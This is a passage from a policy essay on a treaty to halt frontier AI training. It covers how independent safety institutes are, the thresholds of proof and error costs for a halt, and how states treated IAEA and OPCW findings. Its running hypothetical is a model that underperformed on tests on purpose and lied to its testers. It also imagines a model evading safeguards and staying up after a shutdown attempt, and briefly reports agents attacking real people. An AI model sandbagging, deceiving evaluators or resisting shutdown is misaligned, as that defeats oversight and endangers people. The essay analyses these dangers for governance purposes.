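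The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would do little to protect a director who delivered bad news. Under the House Science Committee text (2026), the Commerce Secretary appoints the director through an under secretary and must choose someone with suitable experience. The provision on the director sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal. If the bill had been law in April, Burns could still have lost the job after four days.

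A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also leave the appointment to the Commerce Secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. The companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will have to be reintroduced.

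### What independence would take

Four protections would make it much harder for a government to suppress a finding. With a fixed term, a director would not have to please each new minister to stay in office. If the government could dismiss the director only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct, an unwelcome report would not be sufficient grounds. A separate budget would prevent a ministry from quietly punishing the institute by cutting its funding. A duty to publish would remove officials' choice over whether to release a finding, which they exercised in June.

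The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, formally has all four. It began inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully separate in the 1970s because its investigators often had to criticise that department.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Commerce Department | Ministers | Act of Congress |
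| Term of office | None set by law | None set by law | Five years for each of five members |
| Protection from dismissal | No special protection | No special protection | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Budget | Within NIST's | Within the science ministry's | Its own, with requests sent to Congress and the White House together |
| Duty to publish findings | None | None | A public report on each accident it investigates |

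The board has used this freedom. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Six weeks later, the board said that the helicopter route posed "an intolerable risk to aviation safety". It also revealed that government data showed more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners came too close near the airport. These findings embarrassed the Federal Aviation Administration, which had the data, and the army. The Transportation Secretary backed the board's recommendations the same day and kept the limits on helicopter flights there that had begun two days after the crash.

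A government could suppress an AI institute's findings more easily than a report on an air crash. The public expects a report after a crash because everyone knows it happened, but nobody outside the Californian company knows that its model gave a false explanation, so no one would notice if the finding were never published. A duty to publish would therefore have to apply to every assessment above the treaty's compute threshold, whether or not the testers found anything wrong.

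Britain's own example is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. A 2011 law requires it to publish forecasts and gives it complete discretion over how it makes them. The Chancellor cannot dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. Its forecasts regularly complicate the Chancellor's plans. Parliament could give UK AISI similar protection fairly easily, because no British court could strike down the law.

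### The Supreme Court and dismissal

Congress has less freedom. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The safety board's protection rests on the same principle, that a bipartisan group of experts may need some independence from the president.

The Court has since narrowed the principle considerably. In *Seila Law* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not give such protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because one person with so much executive power must answer to the president. In May 2025, it let President Trump keep two members of labour and civil service boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. That December, it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule the 1935 decision. The justices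 also considered whether courts may prevent a dismissal at all.

In May 2025 Trump dismissed the safety board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued to get the job back. The table's entry on dismissal therefore describes the protection written in the statute, which a president may be able to ignore.

Even if the 1935 decision stands, protecting a single CAISI director from removal would be vulnerable to legal challenge. *Seila Law* left an exception for lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no power to make policy. That exception might cover a director who only tested models and reported the results, but probably not one whose finding stopped frontier training across the country. American law therefore gives treaty drafters a reason to assign testing to a protected national official and the power to trigger a halt to someone else.

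A duty to publish may survive better than protection from dismissal, because it binds the institute no matter who runs it. Congress could require a report within a fixed number of days, and a court could order the institute to release a late one. The president could still classify the evidence, so the law would need to require a short unclassified conclusion, which might state only whether the model exceeded the treaty's limit and how confident the testers were.

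### Could either institute publish an unwelcome finding?

CAISI probably could not publish a halt finding about an American model against the White House's wishes. The June instruction stopped routine reviews of models, and a finding that could halt the whole industry would be far more sensitive. An acting director who defied a similar order could lose the post the same day, and a replacement could withdraw the finding.

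UK AISI's position is less clear. It published a detailed report on its own failure to notice agents attacking real people in July, and its November letter was blunt about the limits of safety methods. But neither went against the government's policy. Burnham wanted to warn the world about AI and asked for the letter to be made public. The institute's independence would be tested by a finding that Google DeepMind had to stop training in London, or by one against an American model in the week of a trade negotiation. The close links that give the institute its influence would then threaten that independence. Leung would be giving the prime minister advice he did not want while helping to run the body that might publish it.

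A separate international agency would be more independent of any one government, although its head could still be removed, as the OPCW's first director-general was. If the treaty relies on national institutes, it could at least make suppression visible. Each institute would have to report on every model above the compute threshold by a known date, and send the report to the trigger authority and its own minister at the same time. The US government could still order CAISI to withhold its report on a Californian model, but the British and Chinese governments would know the day after it was due that it was missing.

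## How certain must the finding be, and what do errors cost?

Suppose the report on the Californian model arrives on time and gives about an 8% chance that loss of control is near. The trigger authority has to decide whether 8% is enough to trigger the halt. If it waits for certainty, it will act only after people have lost control, but if it acts on any doubt, nobody will be able to train anything. The right threshold depends on how bad a late halt would be compared with an unnecessary one.

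### A rule for when to halt

Let p be the probability that loss of control is near, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed alarm. If the authority orders a halt, it makes a mistake only if the danger is not near, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C. If it lets training continue, it makes a mistake only if the danger is near, so the expected cost is p × L. Halting is the better choice when

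p × L > (1 − p) × C

and solving for p gives

p > C / (C + L).

If a false alarm and a missed alarm are equally bad, the authority should halt when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 50%. If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should halt when that probability exceeds 10%.

Legal scholars have long used this formula, which *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) traces to Kaplan's 1967 work on criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure. A halt treaty would usually need a much lower threshold, because missing the danger is the worse error.

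Barten meant the limit of 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, for deciding whether to permit a particular model. Using it to trigger a halt would imply that a missed alarm is about 50,000 times as costly as a false one. That ratio could make sense if losing control means extinction. At $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $8 quadrillion, which is 50,000 times the cost of a $160 billion halt. But if a loss of control did only $1.4 billion of damage, the lowest level that Stix and colleagues class as a national event, the same halt would be justified only if the authority were 99% sure that the loss of control would otherwise happen. The proof required for a halt should therefore depend heavily on how the treaty defines loss of control.

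Barten took the 0.002% figure, or one in 50,000, from nuclear reactors, but it matches neither of the main American goals. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a core-damage goal of one in 10,000 a year and aims for less than a one in a million chance a year of a large radioactive release from a new reactor. As a halting rule, the core-damage goal would treat a missed alarm as about 10,000 times as bad as a false one. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives a stricter core-damage limit of one in 100,000 for France, Russia, Finland and Canada, so Barten's figure falls between their limit and the American one. A large release is probably the better comparison, because a containment building can keep a damaged core from harming anybody outside. The American goal for a large release is 20 times as strict as Barten's figure.

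The regulator also uses its numbers more cautiously than a treaty would. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a proposed policy revision, says the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". It calls the numerical objectives "aiming points" because estimates of reactor risk are still very uncertain. Engineers had decades of experience with reactors by then, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control.

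### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes that a halt works. If a halt had only an even chance of preventing the loss, a threshold of 0.002% would rise to about 0.004%. The formula also counts only the consequences of mistakes. Jellema reports the standard criticism that correct decisions have consequences too, and that including them can move the criminal standard anywhere between 55% and 95%. A justified halt idles the industry just as a needless one does, so both cost C, and the threshold becomes C / L. This makes almost no difference if L, the loss from a missed alarm, is thousands of times C, but if L is only twice C, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

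Another assumption is that everybody can measure both costs on one scale. A halt would cost the United States far more than Kenya, so the two governments could accept the same evidence and still want different thresholds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts such differences even if the signatories appoint their own council of experts to approve relaxing the limits. One government might care most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and governments as a group might be more or less cautious than the council.

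Finally, the formula assumes that the authority decides only once. In practice it would review models repeatedly, and might find in June a danger that it missed in March. That makes a single miss less harmful, as long as the later review comes in time. A pause can also start too early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that has to start before monthly risk passes a ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect resumed development, and finish within the available lead. In its example, the pause that would reduce risk most starts after 9.2 months but does not meet all these conditions. The best pause that meets them starts after 13.5 months and lowers the probability of disaster by 43 percentage points instead of 48.

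### What one positive test is worth

The 8% in the report could come from a test that sounds reliable. Suppose that one frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and that the test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, since the institutes cannot yet state their own. Out of 1,000 models, ten are dangerous, and the test flags nine of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless models. Only nine of the 108 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has an 8.3% chance of being dangerous:

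(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083.

The test clears the other 892 models, and one of those is dangerous. A clean result therefore leaves a risk of 0.11%, still 56 times Barten's limit. An authority that used his limit as its trigger would have to order a halt whatever the test found. With these error rates, the result affects the decision only if a missed alarm does between 11 and 891 times as much harm as a false one. Below that range, a halt is not justified even after a positive result, and above it, a halt is justified even after a clean one. People who start from a 1% chance of danger and expect a missed alarm to cause extinction therefore have a good reason to prefer an immediate ban to a conditional treaty.

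Sceptics start from a much lower probability. Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief at the time of Barten's article, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". If only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, the same positive result raises the chance that the tested model is dangerous to 0.09%. LeCun and Barten could therefore agree on everything the testers did and still draw very different conclusions from the result.

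False alarms also accumulate. If testers review a harmless model four times a year and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. For five companies on the same schedule, the chance is 88%. To keep one company's annual chance below 5%, the testers would have to flag no more than about 1.3% of harmless models.

Repeating the test helps if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Another positive result would raise the 8% to 45%, and a negative one would bring it back to 1%. But if a deceptive model can fool both tests in the same way, the second adds little.

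### Why science cannot set the standard

Testers can reduce both kinds of error only by building a better test. With the test they have, reducing one kind increases the other. A stricter definition of deception, for example, produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases of deception. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

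How much of this risk to take is partly a moral question, as Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

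Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report only probabilities because a hypothesis has no fixed use. For example, how sure a scientist must be that a polio vaccine contains no active virus depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. This argument is weaker for a halt treaty, which fixes the use in advance, so the Californian testers would know that writing "deliberate deception" in their report could stop an industry.

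Scientists also take inductive risks before they have any probability to report, as pathologists did when they classified growths in the livers of rats fed dioxin. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) reports that the seven pathologists who re-examined the slides in 1990 could not agree on which growths were cancerous and settled the matter by majority vote. Hiding the doses from them would not have solved the problem, because the livers from the higher doses showed other damage that an expert would recognise. Larger studies reduce both false positives and false negatives, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

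A treaty also can't simply borrow a threshold from science. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, argue that this convention suits policy badly because it stays the same whatever the consequences of an error. American courts have had the same problem, and *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* cites a case in which the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let statistical significance determine whether information was material to investors.

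### What the legal standards would demand

Courts already have standards that reflect how harmful errors would be. Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards, so the probabilities for reasonable suspicion and for clear and convincing evidence in this table are only illustrative.

| Standard | Probability | What it implies about errors | What it would demand in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | About 20% | A missed alarm is four times as bad | Specific facts, such as the low score and the false explanation |
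| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | Both are equally bad | Evidence that loss of control is more likely near than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | A false alarm is three times as bad | Strong evidence that the model deceived its testers and could defeat the company's safeguards |

All three standards of proof look too demanding for a possible catastrophe. Requiring clear and convincing evidence that loss of control is near would imply that a needless halt is three times as bad as failing to halt when a halt is needed.

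The treaty could avoid this by changing what the authority has to prove. Some legal systems let courts restrict people who are likely to commit crimes, and Jellema notes that several of them separate the probability of a future crime from the court's confidence in that probability. A treaty could likewise use a familiar standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and require the authority to prove only that the risk of loss of control exceeds 1%. Jellema also cites a definition of risk that would help with the drafting. It specifies an outcome, a period, a probability and the absence of any intervention. For a halt, this might be a 1% chance of losing control of a frontier model within a year if training continues.

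Experts could still disagree about whether the risk was 0.5% or 5%. The think tank GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* says that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that AI companies' thresholds are mostly qualitative, but that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

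The precautionary principle, which sounds more suitable, covers very different rules. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version would let the authority act on the 8%, but the authority would still have to compare C with L to judge whether a halt was cost-effective. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Since nobody can yet show that for frontier training, such a rule would start the halt on the day the treaty took effect. Kaivanto and Kwon see the principle as a way to correct for scientific thresholds that ignore the cost of errors. A treaty that based its threshold on those costs would have less need for the principle.

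### Who has to prove what

An 8% risk can lead to opposite decisions depending on who carries the burden of proof. Training continues if the authority must show that danger is more likely than not, but stops if the company must show that the risk is below 0.002%.

Passing a dangerous-capability test does not prove that a model is dangerous, as UK AISI and Anthropic found in their own tests. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* addresses this problem. Even if a model helped people with biology challenges in a real laboratory, experts could still credibly dispute that it could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti suggests starting with a result that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as one from a hypothetical randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. Researchers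 would then look for a practical test that was almost as convincing.

For loss of control, an equally persuasive result might be a model that got past the company's real safeguards in a sealed copy of its network and kept running after staff tried to shut it down. Few governments could dismiss that result. But by the time a model passed such a hard test, there might be little time left to act, so this approach reduces false alarms partly by increasing the risk of missing real dangers.

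Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers, who would have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Ideally, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that this is not possible in practice, and suggest that broader risk assessments might have to be used instead.

A developer could present its evidence in a safety case. The developer would identify the hazards, work out how each could lead to disaster, and assess whether its precautions keep the total risk below the regulator's limit. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Marie Buhl and others that the evidence might at first consist of tests showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, and later of mathematical models and formal proofs. UK AISI and GovAI have published a sketch of a safety case covering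 cyberattacks.

The Californian company might argue that its model cannot escape, that it would not try, and that the safeguards would stop it if it did. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), such arguments often assume that a model which does not show an ability in tests probably cannot use it to do harm, and that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives. The model's suspiciously low score undermines the claim that it cannot escape, and its false explanation undermines the claim that it would not try, so the company would have to rely almost entirely on its safeguards.

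There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It holds most of the evidence, and if the authority had to prove danger, the company would gain by not investigating. American asbestos law shows how hard this can be for a regulator. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products. Two years later a court overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The think tank CFG finds that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and a company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that it is safe.

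The main objection is that no developer can currently prove that its risk is as low as 0.002%. A conditional treaty with that rule would in effect be a ban, and governments that doubted the danger would have no reason to sign it. It would also be unfair to make a laboratory in Shanghai prove that its own models are safe because of a model in California.

The treaty could divide the burden of proof. A company whose model had raised a specific suspicion would have to show that continuing was safe, while the authority would have to show danger before halting everyone else. This would also close the gap in the wording that Scholefield and colleagues propose, by applying "should be convinced" to the suspect model and "determine" to the general halt.

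### What a needless halt costs

Critics can argue that a false alarm does much more harm than a few months of lost revenue, partly because it could delay new medicines. Time says that a halt would not affect AI built for a single task, such as finding new medicines, but scientists also use general models. If a needless six-month halt caused an equally long delay in a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, 50,000 people would die whom the treatment would have saved.

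A false alarm would also damage the authority's credibility. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the responsible agency lost his job. After one needless halt, governments would probably demand stronger evidence for the next one, even if the danger were real.

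The most serious harm from a false alarm is the advantage it gives to cheats. The leading American companies are so close together that a secret project that kept training through a six-month halt could overtake all of them. The least careful developer might then be in the lead. A needless halt could therefore increase the chance of catastrophe, which weakens the case for a very low threshold. If it raised that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, a missed alarm could be at most 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, and the threshold would be at least 0.1%, or 50 times Barten's limit. Better verification would reduce this risk. A false alarm could also do some good by giving researchers extra months to work on safety.

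### A low bar for a pause and a high bar for a halt

The authority can take measures between doing nothing and stopping everyone. California lets police and certain clinicians hold someone for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a state must meet the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence to confine someone indefinitely. The Court doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt, and AI testers have the same difficulty.

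Some companies already promise graduated responses. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta says it will pause development while it investigates whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophe, and stop if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. The review recommends more detail on how development would stop, so that the risk never exceeds the limit in the process.

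The threshold formula supports this approach. Suppose that stopping one company for a month does one unit of harm, stopping five companies for six months does 30, and missing the danger does 90. The short pause is then worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is above about 1.1%, and the general halt if it is above 25%. At 8%, the Californian result would justify the pause but not the halt. An independent second test during the pause would either raise the probability to 45%, enough for the halt, or lower it to 1%, just low enough for the company to resume. The harm from missing the danger is set at a modest 90 on the assumption that governments would usually get another chance to catch it. A government that expected extinction would set both thresholds far lower.

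False alarms would also do less damage if each led to a 30-day pause for one company rather than a six-month halt for the whole industry. With four reviews a year and a 10% false-positive rate, a company with a harmless model would lose an average of 12 days a year to pauses. With six-month halts, false alarms from that company's reviews alone would stop the industry for more than two months in an average year.

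A treaty could set the bars as follows:

1. On reasonable suspicion, the company stops training the model and using it for research for up to 30 days while testers examine it.
2. To resume, the company must convince the testers with a safety case.
3. To halt frontier training everywhere for six months, the authority must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the risk of loss of control exceeds a level that governments fixed when they signed.
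4. To extend the general halt, the authority must show the same thing by clear and convincing evidence.

Extending the halt is the hardest step to get right. During a halt, the authority may learn little about what further training would have done, so after six months it might have no better evidence than on the first day. The halt would then lapse even if the danger remained. Governments that feared this more than a stalemate could instead require proof of safety before training resumes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests one possible condition, which is that someone has built a highly capable model whose outputs people can explain through a complete set of features they understand. Nobody can yet explain a frontier model that fully, so this condition could turn a six-month halt into an indefinite one.

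## How states treated findings by nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Even a halt finding that met the highest standard of proof could achieve nothing if governments ignored it. Nobody has made such a finding yet, so the closest evidence of how governments might respond is how they have treated decades of unwelcome reports from nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors.

### How the IAEA reports a breach

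States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check their declarations. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off technical assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

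The Statute uses "shall" for each reporting step, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the process automatic in theory. In practice the Board has considerable freedom, because the Statute neither defines non-compliance nor sets a deadline for reporting it. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can take its steps all at once or one after another.

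The Vienna think tank VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

### North Korea, 1993

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium on one occasion, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused to let inspectors into them, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

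On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. The Independent reported that the two opponents were Libya and China, which was almost the only country with influence over North Korea. The UN Security Council responded on 11 May with a resolution that passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993). The resolution urged North Korea to stay in the treaty and admit the inspectors but contained no sanctions.

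North Korea suspended its withdrawal and negotiated with the United States, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none with Cuba and Russia abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. The inspectors had been right to suspect hidden plutonium, and the Board accepted their evidence within months, but the first UN sanctions came more than 13 years after the Board's finding.

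### Iran and South Korea, 2003 to 2006

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. By November 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The IAEA's Board criticised Iran but did not find it non-compliant, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate an end to the enrichment. After those talks faltered, the Board found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005, with 22 votes in favour, Venezuela against and 12 abstentions.

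Even then the Board waited another four months before reporting Iran to the Security Council, on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions. China and Russia, which had abstained in September, voted in favour on the understanding that the Council would not act before March. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions in December 2006.

The IAEA's Board was much more lenient with South Korea. In August 2004 the country's government told the agency that scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was 77% enriched, far closer to weapons grade than anything Iran had admitted to. Inspectors also learned that South Korean scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982. In November 2004 the Board's chair said that members were seriously concerned, but that the amounts were small and the work seemed to have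 stopped. The Board did not vote, and it made no finding of non-compliance.

The Board had good reasons to treat the two countries differently. South Korea had come forward voluntarily and then cooperated, while Iran had built an industrial plant in secret. But South Korea was also an American ally, and because the Board had no definition of non-compliance, it could not rule out that the alliance had influenced its decision. A halt treaty would face the same suspicion if the trigger authority excused an American model and then issued a halt finding over a Chinese one with similar test results. With written criteria, the authority would at least have to explain why it had treated the two models differently.

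### Iraq, 2003

Powerful states may also act against what inspectors report. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to prove that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors returned that month. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, said that his team needed months to finish.

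The United States and Britain could not win enough votes for a resolution authorising force and invaded Iraq anyway less than two weeks later. The American-led team that then searched the country concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed and could not, partly because it had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. A rule that requires a company to show that its model is safe creates a similar risk. The Californian company might have fixed the deception and still be unable to prove it, so the treaty should specify in advance what evidence would be enough.

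### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Most of the activity there dated from before 2004.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of supplying a pretext. The finding made that accusation easy to believe, though it probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had been preparing for months. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

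The strikes also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June for safety reasons. In September the Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member could veto. Kitsell (2025), speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, counted six reimposed resolutions. China and Russia do not recognise them.

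A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the combatants hit nuclear sites again. On 9 September, 15 months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to three with eight abstentions, and The Express Tribune (2026) names the opponents as Russia, China and Niger. According to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), it was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years.

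Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that by late November Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA had put at about 440 kilograms just before the first strikes. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

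Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran still promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed. Whoever is to blame, the inspectors have known much less about the uranium since the bombing. If a government responded to a halt finding by sabotaging a foreign laboratory, the trigger authority might likewise lose track of the model it was worried about.

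### Syria and the power to assign blame

The OPCW began its investigations in Syria with less authority than the IAEA has. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and promised to give up its chemical weapons. New reports of attacks soon followed. The OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to identify the attacker.

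In August 2015, with Russia's support, the Security Council filled that gap by creating the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism. According to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, a specialist's analysis, the mechanism usually found Syrian forces responsible. It also blamed the Islamic State group for some attacks.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the mechanism was to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew the mandate, and Russia vetoed the renewal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Russia wanted the Council to read the report first, and Britain accused Russia of trying to "shoot the messenger". The report then blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia rejected the mechanism's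 findings and demanded substantial reform, as Sanders-Zakre explains in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November and, on 17 November, a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days, which 12 members supported. The mechanism closed that day.

Britain and its allies turned to the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists China, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa among the opponents. *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), published by the Russian Embassy in Nepal, called such initiatives an attempt to politicise the organisation.

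The secretariat's new team published its first report in April 2020, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Using "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof, the team concluded that a Syrian air force jet had twice dropped sarin bombs and that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

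On 21 April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out the decision. No member had lost these rights before. The Trench compares this vote with the 2018 vote and finds that eight states moved from opposition to abstention, two from opposition to support, and none from support to opposition. The figures don't show why, but they are consistent with the idea that a detailed finding can persuade some doubtful states.

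The penalty still came four years after the attacks, and it did not make Syria's government cooperate. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and records. In June 2026 it added undeclared munitions, materials and facilities to the old declaration, which confirmed what the inspectors had reported for years. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

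Syria regained its OPCW rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 without meeting the original condition, which required the Director-General to confirm that it had completed every required measure. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that 19 of 26 issues were still open ten days earlier. In November 2025, members had changed the rule to let the Executive Council decide in light of the progress made. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) specifies that this sets no precedent. Rewarding a cooperative new government was sensible, but governments tired of an AI halt could rewrite the conditions for ending it in the same way.

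### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's finding on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, divided its own inspectors. The attack killed dozens of people on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before the inspectors had reached the scene. On 1 March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

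In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment appeared online. Its author, the inspector Ian Henderson, thought someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. United Nations (2020) records his claim that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. Supporters of the Syrian government concluded that the United States had dictated the result. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) finds clear evidence that the investigators disagreed, but reports the OPCW's answer that such debate was a normal part of its work.

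The OPCW hired outside investigators to look into the leaks. *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* reports that the investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and concluded that Henderson and a second former inspector had deliberately breached confidentiality. Both declined to take part. Director-General Fernando Arias said that the two were not whistle-blowers and "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald.

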